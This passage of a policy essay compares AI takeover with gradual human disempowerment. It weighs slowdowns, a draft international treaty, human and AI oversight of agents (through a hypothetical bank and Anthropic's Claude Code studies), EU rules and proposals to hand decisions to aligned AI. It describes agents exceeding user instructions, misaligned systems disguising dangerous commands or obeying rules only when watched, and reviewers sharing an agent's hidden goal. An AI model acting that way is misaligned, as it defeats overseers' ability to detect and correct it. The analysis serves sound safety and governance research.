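Plan A bans runaway automated research but lets automated production continue, so its central restriction also doesn't address the main cause of workers' declining share of income. *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, a working paper on Stanford's digital economy site, concludes that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically and lower that share. Automating research would speed up these changes but might not cause them alone.

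The dividend should prevent absolute disempowerment, at least while governments keep paying it. The authors project that world output and the average person's wealth will each grow about 200-fold during the 2030s. But the dividend would not restore the bargaining power that people lose with their jobs. And because it comes from the sale of permits for chips and robots, governments would depend on AI for much of their revenue, which is close to the situation Kulveit and colleagues warn about.

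People would still have votes, and better information might help them use them well. The timing also helps, because the deal comes in 2029, when most workers still have jobs and could insist on legal protections before they lose their leverage. Even so, the plan relies almost entirely on elections to keep governments responsive to citizens, whereas today governments' economic dependence on citizens also helps keep them responsive.

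### The case against a pause

Some critics see no reason to slow AI development. The journalist Timothy B. Lee finds Plan A implausible because he doubts that superintelligence would bring near-unlimited power. Mowshowitz disagrees with Lee but accepts that anyone who thinks superintelligence is far off should oppose the plan. These objections weaken the case for slowing down to prevent takeover more than the case for slowing down to prevent gradual disempowerment, which only requires AI that does people's jobs well and cheaply.

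A pause would also delay benefits such as new medicines and higher incomes. Kokotajlo replies that AI at the level of human experts could provide many of these benefits with much less danger, and that even existing models have many unexplored uses. This is a good reply for someone worried about takeover, but it helps someone worried about gradual disempowerment much less, because many of the benefits would come from the same adoption that makes workers unnecessary. That person may have to argue for giving up some of the benefits, or at least waiting longer for them.

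Another objection is that a pause could end under worse conditions than it began. Chips would keep accumulating while developers held back. Kokotajlo estimates that if the agreement collapsed, developers might resume the race with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power, and progress would be faster than if nobody had paused. To address this, Plan A proposes letting rival governments destroy the computing power built since the deal.

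Davidson prefers to ban new data centers and let algorithms keep improving. If the agreement behind the ban failed, companies would need a long time to build the missing data centers. Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative but prefers his own version because nobody can uninvent an algorithm, new designs are more likely than extra copies of old ones to break existing alignment methods, and developers may need the additional chips for the extra computation that alignment requires (the "alignment tax").

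Their disagreement is about how to make a slowdown safe if it breaks down, but it also matters for gradual disempowerment. Under Plan A, the number of AI workers could double once or twice a year as factories produce more robots and more of the chips that AI workers run on. Under Davidson's proposal, the amount of work AI could do would grow only as fast as better algorithms got more out of each chip. Kokotajlo considers the smaller economic transformation a drawback of limiting data centers, but someone worried about gradual disempowerment might consider it the main attraction.

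Plan A's threat to destroy chips also becomes harder to carry out as people depend more on the chips. By 2036 they would be running most of the economy, and destroying them could interrupt supplies of food and electricity. Kokotajlo treats the economic damage as a reason for both countries to keep the agreement. But governments that cannot switch off their AI systems without doing unacceptable harm have already lost much of their control over them, even if every system is obedient.

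A shutdown would avoid much of this dependence if it came soon. Kokotajlo mainly objects that it probably wouldn't last, and that a secret project could eventually overtake countries that had stopped completely. He says he might change his mind if a shutdown turned out to be more feasible and stable than Plan A.

### Which slowdown reduces which risk

The effect of a slowdown depends on what it restricts and when. The judgments in this table assume that the restriction holds.

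| Type of slowdown | AI takeover | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Leading developers wait a few months | Small reduction | Almost no effect |
| All developers stop at today's capability | Large reduction | Large reduction, although adoption continues |
| Slower progress, then a long halt at expert level (Plan A) | Large reduction if alignment research succeeds | A delay of about five years, then much weaker protection |
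| No new data centers, but algorithms keep improving | Uncertain, because new designs may bring new faults | Some reduction, because fewer AI workers can run |
| Limits on where organizations use AI | Small reduction | Large reduction if competitors face the same limits |

Limits on AI use do little to prevent takeover because the danger can begin inside the company that trains the model, before any customer has it. They do still help somewhat, since a misaligned system has less to seize if armies and power grids do not already run on AI. They address gradual disempowerment by directly restricting the replacement of people, but they face the enforcement problems that Mowshowitz describes.

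In the Plan A scenario, governments use permits for chips and robots to hold growth to one doubling a year. They could issue fewer permits to slow growth further. At 10% growth a year, the economy would take about seven years to double, which would give legislatures and voters much more time to respond. But the dividend would also grow more slowly, and each government would have more to gain from secretly exceeding its limit.

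## International agreements

Competition puts those who are cautious about either risk at a disadvantage, whether they are a company that runs more safety tests than its rivals or an army that waits for an officer to choose its targets. An agreement that bound all the competitors would let them take precautions without falling behind each other.

Governments have different reasons to sign such an agreement for each risk, however. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a guide to a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assumes that nobody gains from building a superhuman machine that goes rogue. A government that believed this would want to stop its own developers as well as its rival's. Replacing people with AI, by contrast, gives a government things it wants, such as a faster army and cheaper public services, while its citizens lose influence.

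Governments also have less reason to police each other over gradual disempowerment than over AI takeover. A misaligned superintelligence built in one country threatens everyone, while a country that hands its courts to AI mainly harms its own people. Some protections, however, need no treaty. A country can require human judges without losing trials to foreign courts, but a government that acts alone to restrict AI in exporting industries, finance or the military falls behind.

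### How long an agreement would have to last

Whether the two risks call for the same interventions depends on how often developers accept the alignment tax, and Greenblatt and the defender of the gradual disempowerment paper disagree about this. In their two-team model, the careful team wants its humans to stay in charge and starts anywhere from three months behind its rival to three months ahead. If only the careful team pauses for a month to do alignment work, its chance of ending up ahead and in control falls from one in two to one in six.

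Suppose every new generation of AI needs another month of alignment work. If only the careful team stops to do it, its chance of being ahead is one in three after one stop, one in six after two, and zero after three, leaving aside whether the work succeeds. An agreement that makes both teams stop keeps the chance at one in two while it lasts. If the alignment tax applies only once, the agreement can end after a month. If it applies to every generation, the careful team's chance starts falling when the agreement ends and reaches zero three generations later.

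Greenblatt expects developers to bear the burden of alignment only once, because AI systems that actively try to keep humans in control can help align their successors. The defender thinks the burden would recur even with an aligned system, because establishing that a system can be trusted takes substantial resources. An obedient AI might tell its owners that it can build a successor that will beat every rival and has a 90% chance of being aligned. Some owners would accept. If a company took the same gamble with every generation, the chance that all its systems were aligned would fall below half after seven generations and to 35% after ten.

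The disadvantage of keeping people involved in decisions seems even more likely to recur. Researchers might solve alignment, but people won't think a thousand times faster any time soon. The defender imagines AI systems that can simulate in seconds a meeting in which people would take hours or weeks to reach a decision. As AI gets faster, waiting for people becomes a greater disadvantage, so the parties to an agreement to wait would be more tempted to break it.

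Greenblatt argues that owners can let AI run an organization and still keep the final say over its profits. If that is enough, no treaty ever has to restrict delegation to AI. But owners' control over profits doesn't help workers, such as clerks, who are no longer needed.

Supporting people should become less of a burden over time, unlike waiting for them. Another participant in the exchange asked whether a country that pays its citizens a basic income would lose to one that spends everything on power. Greenblatt estimates that feeding everyone takes about 1% of world output today. Keeping everyone as comfortable as they are now would take roughly all of today's output, but only a tenth of the output of an economy ten times as large. An agreement to support citizens would therefore be hardest to keep in its early years.

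### A draft treaty, clause by clause

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a treaty of fifteen articles. The United States and China would lead it, and other countries would join. The treaty would delay the creation of superintelligence for as long as necessary, potentially decades.

The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, has to keep it in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP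 and two years to reach 10²⁴. The 10²⁴ limit is strict, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as much training.

| Articles | What they do | Effect on gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| I, II, IV | Ban superintelligence and limit training | Large while AI is too weak to replace most people |
| III | Set up a US-Chinese council and a technical body | None directly, but gives two governments more power |
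| V | Move large groups of chips to declared sites | Shows where AI could be running, without limiting its use |
| VI | Track new chips and allow a cap on yearly production | A cap would limit how many AI workers can run |
| VII | Check what the chips are doing | Lets organizations keep running existing models |
| VIII, IX | Restrict research on more capable general AI | Slows general AI but exempts industrial automation |
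| X, XI | Provide for inspections, whistleblowers and disputes | None, because replacing people violates nothing |
| XII | Allow sanctions and, as a last resort, attacks | None, for the same reason |
| XIII | Test new models | Could reveal which jobs AI can do |
| XIV | Review the treaty every three years | A chance to add limits on use |
| XV | Set unlimited duration and terms for leaving | Keeps the training limits in place |

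The articles on chip use illustrate why the draft would do little to prevent gradual disempowerment. Training requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. Inspectors could therefore require slow cables, which would let a data center run existing models but not train new ones. This would be a simple way to stop a secret training run, but a company could still replace as many people as its chips and existing models allowed.

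The research rules could even speed up the replacement of some workers. Work on industrial automation and on robots for specific tasks is "permitted and encouraged", as long as it does not advance general AI. The technical body could also authorize training above the upper limit for uses such as self-driving vehicles. If developers could not build better general models, many would probably turn to these permitted uses. Self-driving trucks, for example, pose very little risk of AI takeover but can replace drivers.

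The draft treaty therefore protects against gradual disempowerment mainly by keeping general AI weak, which works only if the treaty starts early enough. Scher and colleagues did not think the models of August 2025 were obviously capable enough to substantially advance the creation of superintelligence just by being run. They accept that once AI can do much of AI development, inspectors will have to control how people use models as well as how they train them. AI may already have reached that point, since METR found that AI's research work was probably the main reason for faster progress at Anthropic by October 2026.

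A treaty signed now would therefore need some control over the use of AI even if its only purpose were to prevent takeover. But its inspectors would look for AI systems that do AI research, and could ignore a system that decides who gets a pension.

Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the treaty's limits once alignment researchers have a years-long record of success, there is a consensus that their methods would work for superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse are in place. They add that world leaders may want to require progress on unemployment and power concentration. Someone worried about gradual disempowerment should want the original treaty to include a condition about human influence, although there is no agreed way to measure it.

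### Could such a treaty last?

Some countries never join a treaty, and members can leave even if it has no end date. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons took effect in 1970 and has 191 members, but India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea did so after leaving. The United States withdrew in 2019 from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which also had no end date.

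Scher and colleagues try to make leaving their proposed agreement unattractive. A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and then export or disable its large groups of AI chips and its equipment for making advanced chips. It would remain open to attack if it later tried to build superintelligence. These terms would deter withdrawal much more strongly than anything in the nuclear treaty, but they also give a cautious government a reason not to join.

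Technical progress could weaken the treaty even if no country left. The computing power needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen by about two-thirds every year. If that continued, a limit of 16 chips would have to fall below one chip within three years to give the same protection. After four years it would have to cover some home computers, and a treaty that lasted for decades would have to be enforced inside people's homes. The draft restricts research largely to prevent this.

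The two risks also differ in how much cheating a treaty could withstand. A treaty against takeover has to stop every serious attempt to build superintelligence, because one hidden project could produce a misaligned one. A treaty against gradual disempowerment could still work despite many violations. If one country automated its ministries, that would not by itself remove the influence of people in other countries. But the country might gain such an advantage that others followed, which seems much more likely if the country is China than if it is Luxembourg.

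### Inspecting chips and inspecting decisions

Training is unusually easy to inspect because it requires so much specialized equipment. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to print the most advanced ones. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centers with as few as 10,000 H100s, but expect groups of fewer than 100 chips to be hard to find. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them.

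An international limit on delegation to AI might require a person to make the final decision whenever an organization fires a worker, refuses a loan or denies a benefit. Such a rule would cover millions of companies and public offices. The draft treaty allows at most 20 short-notice inspections a year in any one country, unless the council changes the number. This might be enough to investigate suspected data centers, but it would barely cover the banks in one city.

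Inspectors would also struggle to tell an official who considers an AI system's advice from one who approves everything it recommends, because no instrument can distinguish the two. By contrast, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors enforcing the 1987 missile treaty measured neutrons from warheads to tell apart two Soviet missiles that looked identical from the outside, only one of which the treaty banned.

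The closest precedent, the Biological Weapons Convention, still has no formal verification system after decades of negotiation. Fujimoto and Benz blame the mix of governments and private companies involved, the spread of research skills around the world, and the peaceful uses of most of the research. All three problems would be worse for a treaty on delegating decisions to AI, because almost every organization makes decisions and almost all of those decisions are peaceful.

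Kulveit and colleagues propose mandatory human oversight of important decisions, restrictions on AI systems owning assets, and taxes on revenue generated by AI. But they regard limits on AI's influence as stopgaps, warn that people will find ways around them, and think they will fail unless most countries adopt them. Zvi points out that if people increasingly act on instructions from AI, a company can avoid the tax by presenting what its AI systems earn as human income. Countries that tolerated this would attract companies from countries that did not.

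Agreements to limit delegation to AI probably have the best prospects in the military. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that rivals might each insist that the other keep humans in control of its forces. Each could do so without trusting the other's officers, as long as it feared them less than machines that pursue military objectives without compassion. In 2024 the United States and China agreed to restrict AI control over nuclear weapons. Such agreements leave a misaligned AI with fewer weapons to seize and ensure that governments still need some of their soldiers, but they don't stop AI from replacing civilian workers such as accountants.

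Even these agreements rely largely on trust. Fujimoto and Benz note that nobody can verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. If two countries let their own AI systems advise them on how to carry out an arms control agreement, each would have to trust its own system, which it could not fully check, as well as the other country's. Keeping humans in command avoids part of this problem, but only if they actually make the decisions.

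Limiting chips is more promising than limiting decisions. The draft treaty already lets the council cap the yearly production of AI chips, so that a country planning to leave cannot stockpile them. The same cap would limit the number of AI workers, much as Davidson's ban on new data centers would. Inspectors could enforce it without entering offices, and nobody would have to decide which jobs remained human. Of the treaty's clauses, this one would probably do the most against both risks. It would do more against gradual disempowerment if the council based the cap partly on how quickly institutions could adapt.

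### Who controls the enforcers

The council in the draft begins with two members, the United States and China. It decides by consensus, and amendments take effect once its members agree. Other countries can recommend changes but cannot vote on them. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can immediately change the limits on training, chips and research, but the changes lapse after 30 days unless the council approves them. The monitoring system could include a way for the council to switch off chips remotely.

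Under the draft, members could sabotage or bomb facilities that were developing superintelligence. Force would be a last resort, the attacker would have to explain it publicly, and it could not be a pretext for regime change or taking territory. The council would have to review each attack by consensus, and the United States or China would take part in the review even if it had carried out the attack.

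Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse some of these powers, including the centralized control of chips and the tracking of researchers. They reply that the present course is more dangerous, because perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence. This reply is strong if the alternative is a race that ends in an aligned superintelligence. It is a weaker answer to the worry that citizens will lose influence over their own governments, because the American and Chinese vetoes would only protect the two governments from each other.

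A treaty on delegation to AI would need an even more powerful enforcer. Chip inspectors need to know what kind of calculation a data center is doing, but they often don't need to see the data. Inspectors checking delegation would need to know how companies choose their staff and how courts reach their verdicts. Their agency could not read so many records by hand, so it would probably use AI to decide which organizations to investigate, and would thereby delegate much of its own judgment to AI. A government could also use the records to watch its opponents.

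Having more countries on the council would reduce the danger but slow its decisions. National parliaments could also insist on seeing what the inspectors do in their own countries. These safeguards would matter even more if governments went beyond a treaty and centralized advanced AI development in a single project.

### Diplomacy in late 2026

Governments are far from an agreement of this kind, so MIRI proposes starting with much smaller steps. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and each would begin tracking the chips on its own territory. They would then open direct lines between senior officials and warn each other of major training runs. Binding limits would come only after both countries had tested ways to check compliance. Plan A's deal in 2029 would need many of the same preparations.

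On November 9, 2026, six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signers promised to allow outside testing where appropriate and to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

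Outside testing might expose a misaligned model, and incident alerts might stop other companies from repeating a dangerous mistake. Neither commitment would do much about gradual disempowerment, because a ministry can replace its staff with a well-tested model without causing any incident to report.

Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, supported by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The UN would be a natural place for smaller countries to seek the vote they lack under the draft treaty. But a framework without the United States and China would leave out most advanced AI development.

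## Keeping humans in oversight roles

Organizations need people to supervise the AI systems they already use, with or without treaties and slowdowns. People propose human oversight against both risks, but they want overseers to do different jobs. To prevent takeover, overseers would detect when an AI system is doing something harmful and stop it in time. Preventing gradual disempowerment would require them to have the authority to decide what the systems are for and to change course even when nothing has malfunctioned.

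*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Detection protects the ability to achieve goals, since a system that secretly pursues something else will not deliver what its owners asked for. Authority is the ability to set goals, which on this account includes setting new ones later.

### A loan office that does only one job

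A hypothetical bank uses AI agents to handle its lending. The agents can open files and move money as well as write text, and ten employees monitor them. One employee notices that an agent has approved eleven loans to companies with the same address, and that the companies have spent the money on computing power. She stops the payments, and the bank withdraws the model.

The bank has also told its agents to maximize profit per loan. Loans to people who already own property are the most profitable, so the agents favor them, and within five years hardly anyone in the region can borrow to start a business. No agent has broken a rule, so the ten employees have nothing to report. The directors could change the target, but the loan officers who knew the local businesses have left, nobody can predict what the agents would do under a new target, and shareholders would object to lower profits. Detection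 works at this bank, but the directors have little practical power to change course.

A second bank has the opposite problem. Its directors meet borrowers every quarter, change the lending policy in response to valid complaints, and keep enough trained staff to run the office by hand for a month. But nobody checks what the AI agents do between meetings, so the eleven loans go through.

Each job partly depends on the other. The second bank's authority is of little use if a misaligned system can ignore it. At the first bank, it gets harder to stop an agent as the staff who could do its work leave. Once nobody there can assess a loan, the employee who finds the eleven companies has to either leave the agent running or close the office.

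The two risks also call for human overseers in different places. Much of the takeover danger arises inside a few AI developers, so good overseers there could do a lot to reduce it, while loan officers could do very little. To prevent gradual disempowerment, people need to keep their authority in banks, ministries, courts and newsrooms, because that is where they would lose it.

### Do people in the loop add anything?

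Most experiments on people working with AI measure how well they complete a task, not how well people do either of the two jobs. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 300 results from over 100 experiments, mostly with AI that predates today's chatbots. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Together they did worse than the AI alone where the AI was stronger, but better than the people alone where the people were stronger.

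Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's (2026) follow-up on generative AI, in *AutoAnalysis*, covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first analysis. People with AI outperformed people without it by 0.53 standard deviations, which puts the average assisted person ahead of roughly 70% of unassisted people. But in the 171 results that also allow a comparison with AI alone, people with AI performed 0.35 standard deviations worse (0.18 to 0.52) than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone.

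The results varied greatly between experiments. AI agents also did the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Comparing a team with its higher-scoring partner also makes the team look slightly worse than it is, because the higher of two noisy scores is partly luck. Still, two nearly separate sets of experiments found results in the same direction.

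For the loan office, this suggests that a person who second-guesses an AI with a better record of predicting defaults will usually make the predictions worse. That is a reason to remove the person only if predicting defaults is their only job. The AI systems in these experiments were there to help, so the results are little evidence of how well people can detect an AI that hides what it is doing. The experiments also didn't test authority, because the researchers chose the goal and the measure of success.

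Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a direct test of whether people notice dangerous commands from an AI. Claude Code is a programming agent that, until August 2026, asked most users to approve its commands one by one. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it, while an AI reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

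The testers refused only six commands that the AI reviewer allowed. Adding a human check after the AI one would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers also became less likely to refuse dangerous commands as a session went on. They refused about 17% of those that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests.

Anthropic sells the product that won this comparison, and the testers had nothing to lose because the project was not their own. Data from real use also favors the AI reviewer, although this evidence is weaker because users chose their own settings and an AI model graded the sessions. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the AI reviewer.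 The 13.6% figure from the test is probably too optimistic as a guide to takeover, because the test commands were obviously dangerous and a misaligned system would try to make its commands look routine.

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of requests to run a command but reject 39% of the plans it submits for approval. The high approval rate for commands is weak evidence of inattention by itself, since most commands are harmless. The rejection rate for plans suggests that people pay attention when they are deciding what to do rather than whether to allow one more step. It is the closest the company's data comes to measuring users' authority. That authority is limited, because the user has already chosen the goal, and many of the rejected plans may have been bad engineering.

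People supervise AI agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions, which Claude itself classified. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals about 20% of the time, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. But the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent also rose, from 5% to about 9%.

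Anthropic concludes that experienced users have stopped checking every step and instead intervene when something looks wrong. That is plausible, but the study counts interruptions, not the harmful actions that people caught or missed, so it shows how users try to catch problems but not how well they do it. Among businesses that build on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones, which is worrying because mistakes are presumably harder to see in complex tasks.

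In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases and changed what they wanted in 5%. When Claude Code stopped on its own, the most common reason (35%) was to offer the user a choice between approaches. The user still decides in those cases, but from options the agent wrote.

Some evidence favors keeping people closely involved. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real sessions with coding agents, code changes written entirely by an agent introduced security flaws at about 3.8 times the rate of changes people wrote alone and 3.2 times the rate of changes people and agents wrote together. People who leave all the writing to an agent may be less skilled, so human involvement may not explain the whole difference. The agents rarely invited correction, asking for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

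None of these studies follows an organization long enough to show whether its people could still change its goals after years of relying on AI.

### What close oversight costs

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that close oversight can survive competition. They also expect AI systems' work to be too fast, too extensive and too complex for people to follow.

Suppose the loan office receives 2,000 applications a day and a careful check of the agents' work takes 15 minutes per application. The bank then needs about 63 full-time reviewers. If the agents let it handle 20,000 applications a day, it needs 625. A rival that checks nothing can charge less and answer applicants in seconds. The bank could cut the check to one minute and manage the larger volume with 42 reviewers, but a check that short is not very different from clicking "approve" without reviewing the application.

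Hiring more people per decision would not help much either. If reviewers were as inattentive as Anthropic's testers and each missed things independently of the others, about 15 of them would have to look at every command to match the AI reviewer.

Having humans set policy costs less in wages than having them review decisions. A committee that sets lending policy is the same size whether the bank receives 2,000 applications or 20,000. But the committee has to understand what the AI agents are doing, which gets harder as their work becomes more complex. And if it tells the agents to do something the market doesn't reward, such as lending to new businesses at a lower profit, the bank falls behind rivals that don't, and no amount of efficient reviewing will make up the difference.

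Kulveit and colleagues describe another effect that could weaken both jobs. When people expect AI to take over a kind of work, they stop training for it, and companies stop paying for the training, before the AI is good enough to do the work. Few students would spend years learning to judge borrowers if the system they would supervise may soon need no supervisor. The bank might then be unable to find 63 careful reviewers, even if it were willing to pay for them.

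This argument is strongest for ordinary commercial work. An AI developer could still examine a few decisions very closely, such as whether to train a new model or give an existing one access to its own training code. Those decisions matter most for preventing takeover and come up much less often than decisions on loan applications. So competition may leave humans some ability to detect takeover attempts when making these decisions, while steadily reducing their authority over others.

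### AI reviewers

If people are expensive and miss most dangerous commands, an AI reviewer is the obvious replacement. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one, a second model that checks each potentially harmful action before the agent takes it. The reviewer is given the user's request and the agent's proposed action, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision. A quick first check blocks actions when in doubt and flags 8.5% of harmless ones. A slower check, in which the model reasons in writing, reduces these false alarms to 0.4%.

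In a test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what a user wanted, the AI reviewer missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up some proposed code changes has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Because this kind of reviewer compares an agent's actions with human instructions, it still depends on people to say what they want, and it can check less when they leave more unsaid.

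Anthropic tuned the reviewer to catch overeager agents and honest mistakes, and wrote that it did not currently see models pursuing their own goals in practice. The results are therefore better evidence about how the reviewer handles those errors than about how it would handle an attempted takeover. If an agent and its reviewer had both learned the same unintended goal, the reviewer might approve the actions it most needed to block.

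Now suppose the loan office replaces its 63 human reviewers with an AI reviewer and catches six times as many bad loans. The human reviewers could also refuse to apply a policy they thought was cruel, complain to a director, or call a journalist. The bank could not lend without them, and managers had to give them reasons they would accept. Replacing the reviewers removes these checks on the bank, even though its records show that oversight has improved.

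Some of the lost influence goes to other people. Anthropic's reviewer follows a template in which users can set which systems to trust, which actions to block and which exceptions to allow. At the bank, whoever edits the equivalent document would decide in an afternoon what 63 people used to interpret case by case. This concentration of power supports Greenblatt's view that some humans would keep control, but it doesn't help the reviewers or the borrowers.

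The people who remain in oversight roles may also see the wrong cases. Claude Code returns to manual approvals after its AI reviewer blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. This is a sensible use of scarce human attention for detection, but it sends people only what the reviewer has already flagged. The drift toward lending only to property owners happens in ordinary approvals that never trigger an alert.

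The bank may have less to lose than it seems. Reviewers who approve nearly everything have little influence to begin with, and they might have more if they spent their time on plans instead of single actions. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 analysis offers some support for this, since it found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although this is a correlation. But the bank has no commercial reason to keep 63 people working on plans once it no longer needs them for checking. Each remaining person would also have more work to understand, since Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted the AI reviewer complete about 25% more sets of code changes.

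The bank could serve both purposes at a modest cost by having the AI reviewer check every loan while a few experienced people assess a random sample from scratch, including loans the AI had not flagged. They would judge whether each decision was honest and whether the bank should be making that kind of decision. For their judgment to carry authority, they would need the power to send the lending policy back to the directors.

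### Which job the rules protect

Law can make every competitor bear the cost of oversight. Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for malfunctions, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. They must also be able to interpret the system's output correctly, disregard or reverse it in any particular case, and stop the system.

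The loan office does not have to comply yet. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) lists credit scoring among the high-risk uses, whose rules were due to apply from August 2026. The EU has since postponed them to December 2, 2027, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The date for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, is August 2, 2028.

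Article 14 mainly protects people's ability to detect problems. It is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use a system for its intended purpose or misuse it in foreseeable ways, but it doesn't provide for changing that purpose. An overseer at the bank could reverse an unfair loan refusal, which matters a great deal to the applicant, but would gain no power over what the agents maximize. The article also sets no general minimum number of overseers, so a bank that once employed 500 loan officers might comply with ten.

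Even the detection is mostly unsuited to preventing a takeover. The high-risk list covers areas such as hiring, lending and policing, where the likely harms are errors and discrimination. It does not cover AI developers' own research.

The strictest requirement applies to remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. At least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities. If two people were as inattentive as Anthropic's testers and missed errors independently, together they would catch about a quarter of the errors.

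The requirement on automation bias has a similar weakness. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a journal article, discusses how hard it would be to enforce awareness of a bias. It also argues that because the law focuses on the companies that supply AI systems, it does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Anthropic's experiment illustrates the point about context. The testers' performance fell as they answered more requests, and a warning about automation bias would not have reduced the number of requests. At the loan office, that number is set by the bank rather than by the company that sold it the agents.

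A regulator could test reviewers instead of warning them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if people approve everything as a formality, an agent is more autonomous in practice than it is under the company's policy. The paper recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal, and showing them deliberately flawed proposals, blocked before they can have any effect, to see whether reviewers notice the flaws. These would be good tests of whether reviewers can detect problems. To test the directors' authority, the regulator might require them to change the lending target and then check whether the loans changed as they intended.

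Company rules are the other main source of mandated oversight. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own AI models. The code aims to keep humans in meaningful control of superintelligence, according to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026). THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) adds that the code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around a rule. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and plans to use a revised version to guide its models from 2027.

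If the training worked, people could stop an AI system much more reliably. If an agent at the loan office could not finish an application without opening a restricted file, it would stop and report the problem. But a misaligned model might follow the code only while it expected people to be watching, so people would still need to detect misalignment. Customers may also prefer a rival's agent that finishes the job, which would make the rule an alignment tax.

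The code would also protect part of the directors' authority, because the system would not resist them if they wanted to change the lending target. They would still need to know what to change and be able to afford it, and the code could not help with either. It also would not help the loan officers and borrowers, because they do not instruct the agents. If the directors decided to dismiss all the lending staff, or to give the agents lasting authority over lending policy, a model that put human control first would have no reason to object, because the decision would be an exercise of human control.

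## Letting aligned AI systems make the decisions

A handover is a deliberate transfer of lasting decision-making authority from humans to AI systems that they judge to be aligned. The directors of the bank with the AI loan office would make a small handover if they gave its agents permanent authority over lending policy. The largest version would put one AI system in charge of the world. Some people who mainly fear takeover see a trustworthy AI in charge as the solution, because it could stop misaligned systems from gaining power. People who mainly fear gradual disempowerment may see it as deliberately causing the loss of human control they want to prevent.

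Supporting handover is different from wanting AI to replace humanity. Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026) takes this distinction from an October essay by Scott Alexander. Successionists think AI should rule the Earth even at the expense of human interests, and almost everyone in AI safety disagrees with them. Handoverists put human interests first, but think putting aligned AI systems in control may serve those interests best.

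### The case for handing over

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson objects that Kulveit and colleagues seem to assume throughout that handing decisions to AI is bad. He writes that humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that an aligned AI could be much better in every respect. He compares leaving big decisions to humans with leaving them to a ten-year-old, and concludes that refusing to hand over control to aligned AI could be "a grave mistake".

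He adds that a handover could increase people's effective control. Suppose citizens want a pandemic to end with few deaths and little time out of school, but their officials choose a policy that achieves neither. If a competent, aligned AI chose the policy, the citizens would get more of what they wanted, even though people made fewer of the decisions. However, the handover could also weaken people's ability to set new goals.

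Davidson also thinks that many of the paper's remedies tend to stop AI from replacing people even if there is strong evidence that it is deeply aligned. This is a fair criticism of mandatory human oversight, which would apply however trustworthy the AI was, but it is less fair to the paper as a whole because the paper treats such limits as stopgaps.

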